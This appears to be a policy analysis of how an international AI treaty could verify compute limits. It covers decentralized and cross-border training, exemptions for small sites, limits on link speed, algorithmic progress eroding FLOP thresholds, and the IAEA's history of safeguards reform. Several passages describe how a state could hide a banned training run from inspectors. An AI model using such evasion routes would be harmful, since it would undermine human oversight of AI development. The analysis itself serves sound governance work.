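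Distributed training is becoming more reliable, but still with some loss of efficiency. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow or failing machines. On average, 24 participants submitted work to Covenant-72B at any time, and the system used 17 of the submissions. Douillard, Rush and colleagues deal with failures by letting the other sites carry on when one drops out. In their simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight loosely linked groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for one tightly linked cluster. At that scale, dividing the chips this way would make training more reliable.

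A decentralized run also needs at least as many chips as an ordinary one. At the batch sizes Lidin and colleagues report, training Covenant-72B would have taken about 80 days. The same machines would need nearly six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and well over four years to reach 10²⁵. Inspectors would have much longer to notice such a run than one that a large data centre could finish in a day.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, although their runs had been growing 20-fold a year. It also expects leading companies to avoid decentralized training, since they can afford more efficient data centres. That forecast assumes companies are free to build what they like. If a treaty banned large runs, Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to break it would probably spread the work out and accept the inefficiency. The expense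 would hardly deter a government. The chips for Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $1.6 million to rent at the price Cruz gives, about $50 an hour for eight B200s.

### Large runs without large buildings

When a company spreads a training run across its own campuses, inspectors can no longer assume that one run means one site, but they can still see the sites. The smallest campus in Epoch AI's design would draw 300 megawatts, 30 times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors would have to add the campuses together, and a treaty could require this by counting linked sites as one, as the American rule on rented chips already does.

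Decentralized training is harder to verify because the sites can be too small to notice. The eight B200s of a typical Covenant participant draw about 8 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what satellites can reliably detect. Volunteer projects recruit in public, so inspectors could easily learn that one exists, but a government using the same method on its own machines would have no reason to advertise.

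### Exemptions for small sites

The treaty drafts exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s, on the assumption that so few chips cannot do much harm. Sixty-four such clusters would have 1,024 chips, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a month. By Epoch AI's trend, spreading the run over 64 sites would waste more than half the compute, and the model would be only about as good as one trained at a single site with 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The run would be less dangerous as a result, but it would still be prohibited, and no site would be large enough to require declaration.

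INTELLECT-1's participants had eight H100s each, so they would have been exempt from declaring their machines, yet together they used six times as much computation as MIRI would allow without approval. Covenant-72B's participants would have had to declare theirs, because eight B200s are slightly over the limit.

A lower limit would help less than it seems. MIRI's commentary mentions a limit of eight H100s as a possible next step, but that would still exempt every participant in INTELLECT-1. The Orion run used one chip per participant, so a limit would have to cover individual chips to catch it. MIRI's additional limit on memory helps against methods that need the whole model at every site, but much less against methods that split the model across sites.

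### Limits on link speed

The proposal to limit the data rate between groups of chips works only if training sends far more data between groups than answering users' requests does. A group of 128 chips answering requests, with each chip producing 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, would send about 4 megabits a second. Ordinary training of a 72-billion-parameter model, with an exchange every 40 seconds, would need about 29 gigabits a second, or 7,000 times as much. A limit anywhere between those two rates would slow the training without slowing the answers to users.

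With the compression that Lidin and colleagues describe, a complete update is about 2 gigabytes, so a site that sent one an hour would average about 4 megabits a second. At that rate, inspectors could no longer rely on the amount of traffic and would need to know what it contained.

Anyone using published speeds to set a limit should also choose them carefully. Lidin and colleagues say that each participant's download speed was capped at 500 megabits a second. At that speed, fetching 19 updates of 2 gigabytes would take about ten minutes, but the reported time was 70 seconds. The figures would agree if the cap applied to each of a participant's eight chips.

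Reinforcement learning makes link speed even less informative. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and developers adjust the model to favour the better ones. The sites that produce the answers do much the same work as sites that serve users, and they send back mostly text. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, one such run, used more than 800 machines, and that producing answers took four times as much computation as updating the model. A treaty would have to specify whether producing such answers counts as training, and inspectors would need to see where the answers went.

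A rule on link speed might therefore have been useful only briefly. Google published DiLoCo in November 2023, and Covenant-72B appeared 28 months later. A treaty signed in 2023 could have treated slow links as good evidence that a site was not taking part in a large run, but by early 2026 that evidence would have been weak for models the size of Covenant-72B. Ordinary frontier training still uses very fast links, so the rule would have remained useful against a state that did not try to hide its training.

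### Runs that cross borders

The US-China agreement assumes that each government can account for the training on its territory. If sites in three countries each contribute 4 × 10²³ FLOP to one model, the model exceeds the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP even though no single country does. The agreement would need to count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it takes place. Inspectors would then have to compare records from all three countries, one of which might not have joined the agreement.

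Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole Covenant-72B training run, but identified them only by blockchain accounts, which can change hands. Nobody could assign each account's share of the work to a country from that information alone. Daley, in War on the Rocks, treats runs spread across firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution, and notes that a US-China agreement would depend on other states that host chips.

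Better records could solve part of the problem. A site that takes part in a shared run regularly receives changes to the model that were calculated elsewhere. Inspectors who re-ran the site's work without those changes would get a different model, so they would need a log of what arrived, when and from whom, and a matching entry from the sender. Douillard, Rush and colleagues have built logging that lets Google repeat a run exactly even when its sites work at different speeds. Google built it for debugging and reliability, so a treaty version would also have to resist forgery.

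### Why counting chips holds up better

Distributed training changes where the chips are but does not reduce how many a run needs. It therefore weakens chip inventories less than it weakens searches for buildings, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer inventories.

An inventory would still have to become more accurate. The 1,000 chips that a register might miss, by the earlier estimate, mattered mainly if someone could bring them together in one place. With low-communication training, they could be used while spread across many sites, although less efficiently. Older chips also remain useful for longer. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips in one run without making the model noticeably worse, and Orion-100B used A100s, which are older than the H100. A register that dropped older chip models would lose track of usable computing power.

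Consumer hardware is the weakest point in verification. Pluralis says it trained its model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world, which a register of data-centre chips would leave out. The model was small, so the evidence is early, but it weakens the argument that gaming cards are too hard to combine for training. Registering every powerful gaming card would involve many more owners, most of whom have nothing to do with AI development.

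### A lower limit, a new technique or wider access

For companies that train across their own campuses, a change of definition would probably be enough. The secretariat could count linked sites together, and it would already know about most of them.

To verify decentralized training, inspectors would mainly need wider access. A director general with emergency powers could halve the size limit in a day, but a violator could then use twice as many sites, and inspectors would have many more harmless ones to visit. Matching logs and checking traffic more closely are new techniques, but they would work only at sites inspectors already knew about. To find the rest, inspectors would need a register of nearly every capable chip, the right to visit very small sites, and records from third countries. Under a consent rule, a secretariat could not grant itself any of these.

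How soon states would have to agree to this depends heavily on the ceiling. The largest internet training runs are already within a factor of about two of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a treaty with that ceiling would need such access from its first day. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, those runs would have to grow about 20-fold. That would take a year at the past growth rate Epoch AI estimates, but nearly two years at the pace from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, when computation grew only about eightfold in 15 months.

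## How algorithmic progress erodes compute thresholds

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips a training run needs, whereas distributed training only spreads them over more sites. As researchers find better methods and data, developers can reach a given capability with less computation. A treaty that keeps its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore permits more capable models each year, even if every party obeys it.

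### How long a margin lasts

Suppose states believe that a dangerous model would take 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and they set the ceiling at 10²⁴ to leave a tenfold margin. If the computation needed falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the dangerous model takes:

10²⁵ / *g*ᵗ FLOP

The margin runs out when *g*ᵗ reaches 10, which happens after:

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g* years

| Yearly fall (*g*) | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after two years for what takes 10²⁵ today |
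|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

At the lowest of these rates, the ceiling would last about two years. At the highest, the dangerous run would need less than 10²² FLOP after those two years. MIRI's agreement starts to require approval at 10²² FLOP, so nobody would have to report the run.

Each further tenfold cut in the ceiling adds only as many years as the first, so at *g* = 6 a hundredfold margin would last 2.6 years. Part of that margin would disappear before the treaty began. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* envisions the agreement taking one to two years to come into effect. At a sixfold fall each year, the computation needed would drop by a factor of between 6 and 36 in that time. Revisions also take time. The United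 States has needed up to 14 months to change its definition of a restricted chip, long enough for an eightfold fall at the same rate.

### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper takes a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learns from, and adds calendar time, so that each passing year has the same effect as a larger model and more text. As an example with invented numbers, if a year of research has the same effect as 1.5 times as many parameters and twice as much text, it is equivalent to three times as much computation, because training computation is proportional to the product of the two. Using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, the paper found that the computation needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight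 months. The estimate covers only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its data end before the present generation of models.

The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. To separate the effects of better algorithms and more computation, they looked at families of Llama models, which Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. Leading models also gained 0.297 units a year beyond what extra computation explained. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is about 6.

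That calculation depends heavily on the 0.168 figure, which comes from only 12 models in three families. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 to 50.

The two highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, Scher traced how the smallest training run that reached it shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

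One of his examples is easier to check than the averages. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would fall fortyfold in a year.

In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, but still thought that 3 was too low. Scher and the critic then forecast how much computation it would take by late September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model that had used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Scher expected about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the critic about 3 × 10²³. If either forecast was right, the treaty would have banned the original model but allowed an equally capable one within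 a year.

Scher measured *catch-up*, the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Catch-up can be fast because developers know the goal is achievable and can train small models on the output of large ones. Progress towards a capability that no model has yet reached may be slower. A treaty meant to stop the spread of capabilities that today's best models have should therefore use a catch-up rate. For superintelligence, which nobody has built, the rate of progress at the frontier matters more, and it is harder to measure.

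Newer work has not settled the figure. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found that progress shared across the industry cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. But the best models improved faster than the average. The smallest training run by a major developer to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, shrank from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. Under MIRI's rules, such a run would have needed approval at the start of that period but not at the end. Mertens and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures largely to techniques that individual companies keep to themselves.

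The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on research from 2024, puts the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency at a factor of 2 to 6. A more recent review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, offers a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At that best guess, a tenfold margin in a compute threshold would last a year, but across the range it could last from seven months to more than three years. All these estimates are based on prediction error or benchmark scores, not on how much computation it takes to reach a dangerous capability, which is the figure a treaty would need.

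### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formula assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by removing well-known improvements from a small model. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements it tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at small scale.

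Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at the scale of 2023.

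If this is right, a ceiling would itself slow the erosion, because part of the measured progress came from applying the same few ideas to ever larger training runs, and a treaty would stop the runs from growing. From these experiments, Epoch AI calculates a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for training runs of 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last nearly three years. Epoch AI warns that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

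In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which capability is the product of training computation *T* and algorithm quality *A*, but improvements in *A* stop helping once *A* exceeds *T*. If computation is fixed, capability cannot exceed *T*². The appendix also gives a reason to doubt this model. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because companies were building large runs, and a compute ceiling would give them a strong reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

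Better data may also avoid the limit. Epoch AI thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really progress in selecting and generating training data, and notes that models improved in the year before its review though training compute grew little. The historical rates may therefore overstate erosion under a treaty, but setting a ceiling on that assumption would be risky.

### What a limit on pre-training misses

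After pre-training, developers improve a model through *post-training*, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with about ten times the training computation. None of the estimates above fully captures such gains, because companies publish little about how much computation post-training uses.

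MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models restricts how much computation a developer uses, not how much the model improves. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training that teaches a model to reason can require very little computation.

*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, creates another gap in compute thresholds. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training computation. Analysts usually count only the computation used to train the small model. Since MIRI would let people keep using models that had exceeded its ceiling before the agreement, a developer could use one of them to teach a new model that stayed below the ceiling. A treaty could count the large model's computation too, but inspectors would then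 have to know where all the training data came from.

*Inference*, the computation used when someone runs a model, is even harder to include. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts. If a user runs it 50 times and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of getting at least one is 92 per cent, with no further training. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more computation on each answer. None of the American, European and British thresholds the paper reviews counts inference.

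This also affects the estimates of progress. The newer Qwen model in Scher's example needed a tenth of the training compute but cost more to use, because it wrote much longer answers. Part of the apparent fall in computation was therefore a shift from training to use.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference computation. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the computation would get the same score if its users ran it with ten times as much. This score would describe a model better than training computation alone, but it would be hard to use as a treaty limit. Developers can declare a training run before it starts, but nobody knows in advance how much computation people will use to run a finished model, especially if they have their own copies.

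Current tools for monitoring how models are used are also too weak. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control inference. Commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them, but he rated none adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself, as in the US-China example.

How much this matters depends on how much inference a dangerous task requires. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that if a task requires a great deal, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. Scher cites an experiment in which a model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If other dangerous tasks are as cheap, monitoring large clusters would not prevent them.

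### An outdated rule and an outdated measurement

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Either part can fail without the other. Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the ceiling, and inspectors confirm the figure, but the finished model can help design a biological weapon. Verification has worked, but the ceiling is no longer low enough to exclude dangerous models. If the developer had instead used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and deceived the inspectors, the measurement would have failed even though the ceiling might be sound.

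Updating a compute ceiling only requires changing a number, but replacing an outdated method of measuring compute requires a new technique or wider access. Lowering the ceiling would not fix the measurement problem, because a developer who could hide compute use above the old ceiling could probably still hide it above the new one.

Writers on thresholds often discuss outdated thresholds and self-reported figures together. In his earlier survey of hardware mechanisms, Ansari criticises the European threshold for staying fixed while the computation used in leading models doubled about every six months, and criticises regulators for relying on figures that companies report themselves. Solving either problem would leave the other in place. Larger training runs push more models above a fixed threshold, including some that may be harmless, while better algorithms let capable models stay below it.

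The problems are still worth treating together, though, because when states lower a ceiling to keep up with algorithms, inspectors have to find smaller violations with the same instruments. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 H100s, inspectors had to account for about 90 per cent of a month's chip-hours to rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out a run of 10²³, they would have to account for 99 per cent. False entries would make up about 1 per cent of the records instead of 10, so inspectors would need to re-run about 300 entries instead of 30 for the same chance of finding one.

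Hidden chips would become a greater problem too. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor more and more hardware, or start with nearly all of it. The 16 H100s allowed under the exemption would need about five years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, six months for 10²³ and 18 days for 10²². Algorithmic progress would make the hundredfold cut from five years to 18 days in 4.2 years at *g* = 3, or in 20 months at *g* = 16.

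Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed falls, finding hidden sites would become impractical first. Monitoring declared chips would hold up better, because inspectors watch each chip whatever the ceiling is. Tracking new chips from the factory would also hold up better. Algorithmic progress would therefore require frequent parameter changes from the start, and wider access once a violation could fit into clusters that nobody has to declare.

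### Low limits and a poor proxy

MIRI proposes a low ceiling mainly because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. Researchers can predict how a model's average error will fall as training grows, but not which abilities will appear. Their predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP, its proposed ceiling, will not be enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It also thinks leading models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research.

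A higher threshold would be easier to monitor, because inspectors are far more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴. MIRI acknowledges this but gives it little weight. Its ban would also be a considerable burden, because a run at the proposed ceiling costs only around a million dollars, and many of the developers covered would be nowhere near building superintelligence.

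Some critics consider computation a poor proxy for risk at any threshold. Ansari reports computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and that more computation does not always mean more risk. Figures from Mertens and colleagues partly support this. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of each unit of computation as models at the 10th. Two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore produce models with very different capabilities. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to the amount of computation, so a ceiling should still considerably limit the most capable models.

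MIRI agrees that it would be better to limit capabilities directly, but developers can estimate computation in advance and inspectors can check it afterwards. This justifies requiring developers to declare large training runs better than it justifies banning them. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a declaration rule only requires its developer to fill in some forms and perhaps accept a few tests, whereas a ban stops the project. Neither rule covers a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

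### Slowing the erosion by restricting research

An agreement could also try to reduce *g*. MIRI's version restricts research that would make training more efficient. In runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would look for newer ones. If such rules cut *g* from 6 to 1.5, a tenfold margin would last 5.7 years instead of 1.3, giving states more time to agree on each new ceiling.

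Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers cannot unlearn a published method.

It would be difficult to check that nobody does the research. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly. Barnett also notes that few people can advance the frontier today, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. But a government that would not open a military data centre to inspectors would probably not open a classified laboratory either. Inspectors would also need to read the code of permitted runs to recognise a forbidden algorithm. States would have to accept much more intrusive inspection in order to change the ceiling less often.

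Automating AI research could make the restrictions ineffective, because interviews would reveal less and progress might speed up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated AI research with a fixed amount of computation and a fixed number of human researchers, and found that the research accelerated itself in 49 per cent of simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improved. Research never accelerated in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, but it did in 85 per cent of those where efficiency improved fastest. If research accelerated, *g* would rise each year, and reviews scheduled according to past rates would come too late.

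## How long the IAEA took to strengthen its safeguards

In 1991 the IAEA learned that its inspectors had missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It then took about four and a half years to start using a new measuring technique, and almost six to agree on the text of new access rights, which some states have still not accepted. An AI inspectorate might have less time. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a compute threshold set with a tenfold margin would lose that margin in about two years.

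### What inspectors had missed in Iraq

*Safeguards* is the IAEA's name for its checks on civilian nuclear material. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which covers all its nuclear material. The state declares what material it has and where it is, and inspectors compare the state's accounts with their own measurements.

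For 20 years, IAEA inspectors did little beyond checking declared plants. Rockwood explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that they assessed each plant separately and looked for secret production inside declared plants, especially research reactors, but not elsewhere in the country. Better measurements at those plants would therefore have done little to expose a programme hidden elsewhere. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, compared this to a man looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

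The IAEA already had the legal authority to look beyond what states reported. Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a model text negotiated in 1970 and 1971, which gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material. According to Rockwood, a senior IAEA lawyer until 2013, the negotiators rejected a proposal to confine inspections to what the state reported. The obstacles were practical rather than legal, as the secretariat acknowledged in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), a collection of reports and Board records.

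The calculations below start from 18 July 1991, the date of a Board paper on Iraq cited in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Blix was addressing the Board on the wider problem by September, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1994). By then the weakness had existed for about 20 years. Revision time excludes those years, and it would also exclude any time an AI inspectorate spent unaware of a hidden cluster.

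### A right that inspectors could rarely use

The Board's first response was quick. In February 1992, seven months after the paper on Iraq, it reaffirmed that the IAEA could use *special inspections*, which go beyond routine visits, to make sure a state had declared everything. States did not have to sign anything new, because the Board was interpreting their existing agreements.

Inspectors could gain a formal right within months and still be unable to rely on it in practice. The Board expected special inspections of undeclared places to be rare, and Blix said requesting one tended to antagonise the state. In February 1993 the Board called access to further sites in North Korea "essential and urgent", but two years later the secretariat was still reporting problems in verifying that country's material.

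### Programme 93+2

The secretariat needed methods it could use routinely. An advisory group recommended some in April 1993, and in December the secretariat presented Programme 93+2, a plan to evaluate new measures and make proposals within two years.

The most important new technique was environmental sampling, which works because any industrial process loses a little of its material. Inspectors can wipe surfaces or collect soil, water or plants. A laboratory then analyses either the whole sample, which gives an average, or individual particles. The secretariat estimated that whole-sample analysis cost between $400 and $3,000 a sample and particle analysis about $10,000.

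The first trial took place in Sweden in September 1993, three months before the secretariat formally presented the programme. By January 1995 inspectors had held trials in 11 countries. Samples taken in or near a building gave specific evidence of current activities there, and sometimes of past ones.

The trials also helped to settle whether inspectors had the legal authority to take samples. The model agreement lets them use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The secretariat argued that successful trials met this condition, so inspectors could take samples wherever they already had the right to inspect. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, staff could introduce a new technique by proving it in trials, without asking states to sign anything.

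Some of the other measures went beyond the existing agreements, so in May 1995 the secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained the measures it believed it could already take, including sampling at places open to inspectors and some inspections without notice. Part 2 contained the measures that would need new legal authority from each state.

Several governments disputed the secretariat's view of which measures it had the legal authority to apply. India's legal experts thought that sampling required mutual consent, and its delegate feared that samples in the wrong hands might reveal activities unrelated to nuclear programmes. Cuba wanted the secretariat to apply a measure only if the country concerned agreed that it was lawful. To guard against leaks, the secretariat promised to code the sampling locations, send some samples to several laboratories at once and mix in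 control samples.

In June 1995 the Board agreed to "take note" of the plan for Part 1 and urged states to cooperate, on the understanding that the secretariat would consult them individually about the arrangements. Rockwood explains that taking note acknowledges information without approving or rejecting it. This allowed the secretariat to go ahead without India and Cuba having to concede the legal point.

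Sampling and unannounced inspections began in early 1996. While states were still negotiating Part 2, the IAEA reported that inspectors had introduced these measures in "tens of countries". Measures that relied on information from governments moved more slowly. The secretariat sent a questionnaire on national accounting systems to 59 states and two regional bodies and had 25 replies by the end of July 1996, according to the IAEA's follow-up report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996).

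### The access that needed a new agreement

During routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant. Part 2 would have let them go anywhere on a nuclear site, and to other places connected with a state's nuclear work. It would also have required governments to describe nuclear research that used no nuclear material, name the manufacturers of important equipment and disclose their plans.

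By February 1995, inspectors had already tested this kind of access in 27 visits in four countries, 25 of them without notice. Preparing the longer declaration had taken Finland three person-weeks and Canada two person-months.

Other governments expected more trouble. Brazil's delegate said that one installation there bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become open to inspection. The United States supported the programme but thought unannounced visits to non-nuclear sites would be hard to reconcile with privacy rights. Australia's delegate said that the countries raising concerns had not taken part in the trials, but South Africa and the United States had both hosted sampling trials and still had reservations. Where the pattern did hold, the reason may simply be that the most willing countries had volunteered for the trials.

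The secretariat circulated a discussion paper in December 1995, a second draft in February 1996 and a formal text in May. In June the Board set up a drafting committee, and 61 states sent representatives to its first meetings in July. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, almost two years after it let Part 1 proceed.

The negotiations also strengthened the proposals in some ways. In June 1995 the secretariat did not expect to ask for access to equipment manufacturers' premises, but according to the IAEA's later summary, the protocol includes access to manufacturing and import locations. It also allows inspectors to take samples beyond declared locations when the IAEA considers this necessary. The United States had asked in 1995 to keep wide-area sampling as an option.

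The Board could approve only a model protocol, and each state then had to bring its own into force. Once a state has done so, the IAEA can, after further evaluation, draw the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Without a protocol, it reports this only for the material the state has declared. The IAEA drew the first broader conclusion in 1999, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), so at least one state had a protocol in force by then.

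States were still adopting additional protocols 17 years after the Board's decision. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) records that two more entered into force in 2014. Roughly 140 states had one in force by 2024, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia did not. In countries without one, the IAEA still lacks the routine access it sought after Iraq.

### The dispute over the State-Level Concept

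States argued for two years about the next major reform, although it gave inspectors no new instruments and, in the secretariat's view, no new rights. Under the old system, written criteria set how often inspectors visited each type of plant and what they did there, so similar plants received similar inspections in every country with the same kind of agreement.

From 2001 the secretariat wrote an individual plan for each state that had received the broader conclusion. At first these plans relied mainly on the old criteria. The secretariat later developed a fuller version, in which staff identify every technically plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. A country that has only a reactor, for example, might divert used fuel and extract plutonium from it at a secret plant, so inspectors would look for signs of such a plant, perhaps by taking samples at research institutes.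 The staff rank the routes, choose measures for each and put these measures into a yearly plan. They also consider six *state-specific factors*, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation with the IAEA and the agency's past experience there.

The aim was largely efficiency. Rockwood explains that once inspectors were confident a country had no secret plant for extracting plutonium, they could visit an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times. In the five years to 2014, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent and the IAEA had to cover 136 more facilities and other locations, without a matching increase in its resources.

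The secretariat introduced the reform gradually. It presented a framework to the Board in 2002, and the Board took note. The name "State-Level Concept" first appeared in the annual safeguards report for 2004, in which the IAEA also announced that it would extend the approach to all states with comprehensive agreements. From 2006 the IAEA's General Conference encouraged this work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), the changing names confused some governments. They could not tell whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the State-Level Concept were the same thing, or whether the IAEA's investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use elsewhere.

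In 2012 Russia openly challenged the concept, and other states shared some of its concerns. Critics suggested that the staff were making decisions "behind closed doors". The General Conference asked Yukiya Amano, then the director general, for an explanation, and in August 2013 he issued an 11-page report. The Board took note of it, but several states wanted more detail. The secretariat held six technical meetings with them between January and July 2014, and in August Amano issued a supplement of more than 60 pages.

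#### Russia's objections

Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, argues on his government's behalf that the old criteria had protected states from political pressure, because the number of inspections depended on the type of plant and the amount of material. If the staff could choose the number, they might reward some countries for political loyalty and put pressure on others. Of the six factors, he considers a state's cooperation and the IAEA's experience with that state subjective, because both depend on the staff's opinion.

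He was also concerned that the staff could use information from other governments, organisations and even private individuals. A hostile government might feed them false allegations, or its intelligence service might use inspectors to check its own leads. Cuba had made a similar objection in 1995, when it asked the IAEA to exclude intelligence data altogether. Russia wanted the secretariat to use outside information only if the source supplied it officially and openly, and to defend the information's credibility before the Board.

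Russia also proposed that if staff found signs of undeclared activity in a state without an Additional Protocol, and the state's explanation did not satisfy them, they would have to report to the Board and let it decide what to do. Berdennikov accepts that when the Board approves a safeguards agreement, it authorises the director general to carry it out. But he maintains that member states may still set the main rules for doing so, especially once inspections differ from country to country.

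#### The secretariat's defence

Rockwood replied that the staff were doing what member states had repeatedly asked of them. She was more worried that the dispute had reopened the question settled after Iraq. Some critics now argued that inspectors could follow up signs of undeclared activity but had no right to look for them. She warned that if this view prevailed, a country such as Iran could block investigations, and inspectors might have to go back to checking mainly what states declared. Russia's challenge also surprised her, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of its own.

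Russia's motives do not settle whether it was right about the staff's discretion. The IAEA called all six factors objective. Parts of them are, such as whether a state submits its reports on time, but how well a state cooperates overall is harder to judge objectively. Russia's remedy for outside information could have deprived inspectors of tips they sometimes need to find undeclared sites, because a government that had to reveal publicly what it knew about a secret plant might prefer to keep quiet. The IAEA said the overwhelming majority of its information came from states' submissions and its own work, which suggests that the restriction would have affected few cases, though perhaps these would have been the most important.

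#### The assurances and the outcome

Amano's supplement offered several assurances. The reform would not create new rights or obligations or change how existing ones were interpreted. The staff would not use it to obtain Additional Protocol access from states without a protocol. They would consult each state when writing and carrying out its plan, and accounting for nuclear material would remain central to their work. Berdennikov welcomed these assurances and a statement that the aim was not to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

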